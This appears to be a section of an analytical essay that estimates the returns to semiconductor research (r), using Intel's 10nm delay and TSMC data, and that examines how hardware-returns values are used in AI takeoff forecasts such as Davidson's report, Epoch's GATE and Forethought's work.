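A second reason why Intel's failure has a limited effect is that the density of the best available chips depends on the most successful company, not the average one. Suppose each company has a 30% chance of failing at a node, and the failures are independent. The chance that they all fail is then:

| Companies attempting the node | Chance that all fail |
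|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8% |
| 3 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 9% |

Four companies attempted roughly the density of Intel's 10nm process before 2020, and TSMC's success was enough to advance the frontier. A measure of industry progress based on the best chip in volume production would show TSMC's N7 process arriving in 2018 but might not reflect trouble at other companies.

If a well-run Intel would have reached this density before TSMC, Intel's mistakes still slowed the frontier, but the effect on a long series is small. At the old pace of one doubling every two years, a one-year delay removes half a doubling, out of more than 20 since 1971.

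As companies have left the frontier, the chance that all of them fail at the same node has risen. With 27 independent attempts at 130nm, such a failure was practically impossible. Under the assumptions above, it would happen about once in 37 nodes with the three companies left at 10nm, and about once in 11 with two. Progress could therefore become more uneven even if each company's task got no harder.

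However, failures are not independent, because chipmakers buy from the same suppliers. When ASML's EUV light source was five years late, every company had to manage without it. Suppose a shared problem has a 5% chance of stopping every company, and each company's total risk of failure is still 30%. The chance that all fail is then 5.5% with four companies and 11.6% with two. Adding companies protects the industry well against one company's bad decisions, but hardly at all against a delay at a shared supplier.

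Competition also leads several companies to pay to solve the same problems. If one company would have reached the next node anyway, much of what the other three spend adds nothing to the frontier, but all of it counts as research input. Like any other waste, this duplication lowers θ but does not change r as long as the number of companies stays the same.

The number of companies has fallen, though, which should have reduced duplication and made research look more productive. If the useful share of the industry's research rose by 1% a year as companies left, the true r would be 35 / 7.7 = 4.5, below the measured 5.2. Growing waste at Intel would bias the estimate in the opposite direction, and nobody has measured either effect well enough to say which is larger. Some of the overlapping work also wasn't duplication, because Samsung tried EUV before TSMC did and companies learn from each other's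 production.

### The years after 2014

Bloom and colleagues' data end in 2014, a year before Intel announced the first delay to 10nm, and Ricón's end in 2015. Both series therefore include some of Intel's spending on 10nm but almost none of the delay. Even with later data, neither calculation would show the delay as slower progress, because both assume that Moore's law continued at its old pace.

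Extending the series would lower r, but only slowly, because r is averaged over decades. Suppose that from 2014 to 2025 research input kept growing by 6.7% a year while density doubled only every 4.3 years, TSMC's pace since N7. Over those 11 years, input would double 1.06 times and density 2.6 times, which gives an r of 2.4. The average since 1971 would fall only from 5.2 to 4.6. The 2.4 is more useful for forecasting how much density will grow with the next doubling of research input.

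TSMC's own figures suggest an even lower r. Its research spending grew by 15% a year (continuously compounded) from 2018 to 2025. If wages rose by about 4% a year, which is an assumed figure, research input grew by 11% a year. Density grew by 16% a year, and dividing that by the growth in research input gives an r of about 1.5. Without the wage adjustment, r was 1.1.

Intel and TSMC together spent $15.8 billion on research in 2017 and $21.7 billion in 2025, an increase of 4% a year. After the same adjustment for wages, their combined input did not grow, so dividing by its growth rate makes r infinite. Intel's budget stagnated while TSMC's grew, so counting Intel now makes research look more productive.

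Neither result is a good estimate. The calculation for TSMC leaves out its suppliers, includes its growing work on packaging and older processes, and ignores the years between research and production. The combined calculation has a different problem, because dividing one growth rate by the other gives r only while both are steady, and density growth has been slowing. Under the equation, constant input produces such a slowdown, so an economist would have to estimate β from how quickly growth declined. Seven or eight years and a handful of nodes are too little data to do that precisely.

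The slowdown at the frontier still affects the estimate of r more than Intel's waste does. Assuming that Intel wasted half its budget changes the long-run estimate by only 0.2, while using the years since 2018 could reduce it by more than half.

### Hardware values in AI forecasts

AI forecasters also need a value of r for hardware. They usually measure hardware progress by computing power per dollar, not transistor density, and this measure also includes gains from chip design and cheaper production.

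One widely used value of r comes from Davidson (2023), *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, which examines how long AI would take to go from automating 20% of cognitive work to automating all of it. In the full version, the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson writes that computing power per dollar has recently grown by about 25% a year and real investment in hardware research by about 5%, which gives an r of 5. If companies and governments rush to invest, Davidson expects these rates to reach 88% and 17%, a ratio of 5.2. Davidson describes the numbers in this part of the report as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

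The similarity to the 5.2 from Bloom and colleagues is partly a coincidence, since the two values describe different kinds of progress. Davidson's estimate uses data on graphics processors (GPUs) from 2006 to 2022, so unlike theirs it covers most of Intel's delay. But Intel made few of the leading GPUs, so the delay would have had little direct effect on the growth of computing power per dollar, even though Intel's research counts as part of the industry's input.

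The *Takeoff speeds report* puts semiconductor research spending at about $70 billion a year, including Intel's. If the 5% growth rate describes the same total, leaving Intel out would change r only slightly. Intel's research budget grew by 7.6% a year from 2010 to 2021, or about 5.6% after 2% inflation. If Intel accounted for 22% of the total, the other companies' research must have grown by 4.8% a year, and r would be 5.2 instead of 5.

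How a forecaster measures GPUs could matter more. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) describes how Nvidia added circuits for 16-bit arithmetic and specialised units called Tensor Cores, and treats such specialisation as a way to keep improving performance, "at least temporarily". 16-bit arithmetic needs less circuitry than 32-bit arithmetic, so a chip can do more calculations without any advance in manufacturing. At 25% a year, computing power per dollar doubles 5.8 times in 16 years. If one of those doublings came only from using shorter numbers, excluding it would lower r from 5 to 4.1. Designers can shorten the numbers only a few times before they become too short to be useful.

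#### GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, takes its hardware returns from Davidson. It gives a central value of 5.2 and a range of 4.3 to 7.1. *GATE* uses Intel's spending to estimate a separate input, the world's current spending on hardware research. It starts from the $17.5 billion Intel spent in 2022 and assumes that the second-largest company spends half as much, the third-largest a third as much, and so on for 100 companies. The total is about $90 billion, which it rounds up to $100 billion.

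Intel's budget therefore affects θ in *GATE* but not r. If the calculation started from TSMC's $5.5 billion instead, the total would be $28 billion, and θ would have to be about 18% higher to match the current rate of progress. Each dollar would then be more productive in the model, but the exponents would stay the same.

The exponents in *GATE* raise a larger problem, because they don't produce an r of 5.2. The model starts with a λ of 0.4, borrowed from research on a chess program, and divides it by 5.2 to get a β of 0.0769. It then reduces λ to 0.14, on the grounds that spending more money increases the amount of research labour less than proportionally. It leaves β alone, so the default settings imply

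r = 0.14 / 0.0769 = 1.8

The *Takeoff speeds report* compares computing power with real investment, so its estimate of 5.2 already measures the returns to money. The reduction to 1.8 would make sense if 5.2 measured the returns to labour instead. *GATE* seems, in effect, to have applied the discount twice, and a β of 0.027 would have preserved the original estimate. Even so, 1.8 happens to be closer to TSMC's recent record than 5.2 is.

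#### Forethought's adjustments

Davidson and colleagues also start from an r of about 5 and adjust it for the case where AI does the research. They assume that human thought makes up 60% of the inputs to hardware research, and equipment and materials the rest. Doubling only the thinking then has 60% of the effect of doubling all the inputs, which reduces r to about 3. Better chips would also let companies train more capable AI systems, not just run more copies of the old ones. They estimate that this roughly doubles r, to about 6. They lower it to about 4 because returns diminish over time, and lower it further because experts think current chip technology is approaching its limits.

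They still expect r to be "comfortably above 1" and give a chance of about 65% that automated research on chip technology would accelerate by itself. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the same historical estimate, that computing power per dollar doubled about five times for each doubling of research. It estimates that chips could improve about 100-fold, or fewer than seven doublings, within the current technology, and about a million-fold before reaching a basic physical limit on energy use.

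Correcting for waste at Intel would hardly affect this argument. Starting from 5.4 instead of 5.2 raises the value after the first two adjustments from 6.2 to 6.5. Starting from the recent TSMC estimate of 1.5 gives 1.8. The later reduction for diminishing returns should then be smaller, since a recent estimate already reflects some of them, but r would no longer be comfortably above 1.

A forecast about AI chips that starts from TSMC's density is probably too pessimistic, because designers have also found ways to get more computing power from each transistor. *GATE* assumes that computing power per dollar is now growing by 27.5% a year. If research input across the industry were growing by 11% a year, as at TSMC, r would be 2.5, and the first two adjustments would raise it to 3. But the calculation should also include Nvidia's research budget, and if that has grown faster than TSMC's, r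 is lower.

The 60% share for human thought is also uncertain. In the example of Intel's 150-day loop, the exponent on extra staff was only 0.15. If that exponent applied to the whole industry, an r of 5 would fall to 0.75 before the adjustment for more capable AI. An exponent of 0.15 is too low for a forecast over decades, but it may be more realistic for the first few years after AI takes over the research, when the factories would be much the same.

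A lower r for chips would not rule out acceleration in AI as a whole. Davidson and colleagues add the r of each feedback loop to judge whether the loops would accelerate together, and they put the r of AI software at around 1. By their method, a chip technology loop with an r of 0.5 would slow down alone but could accelerate in combination with software.
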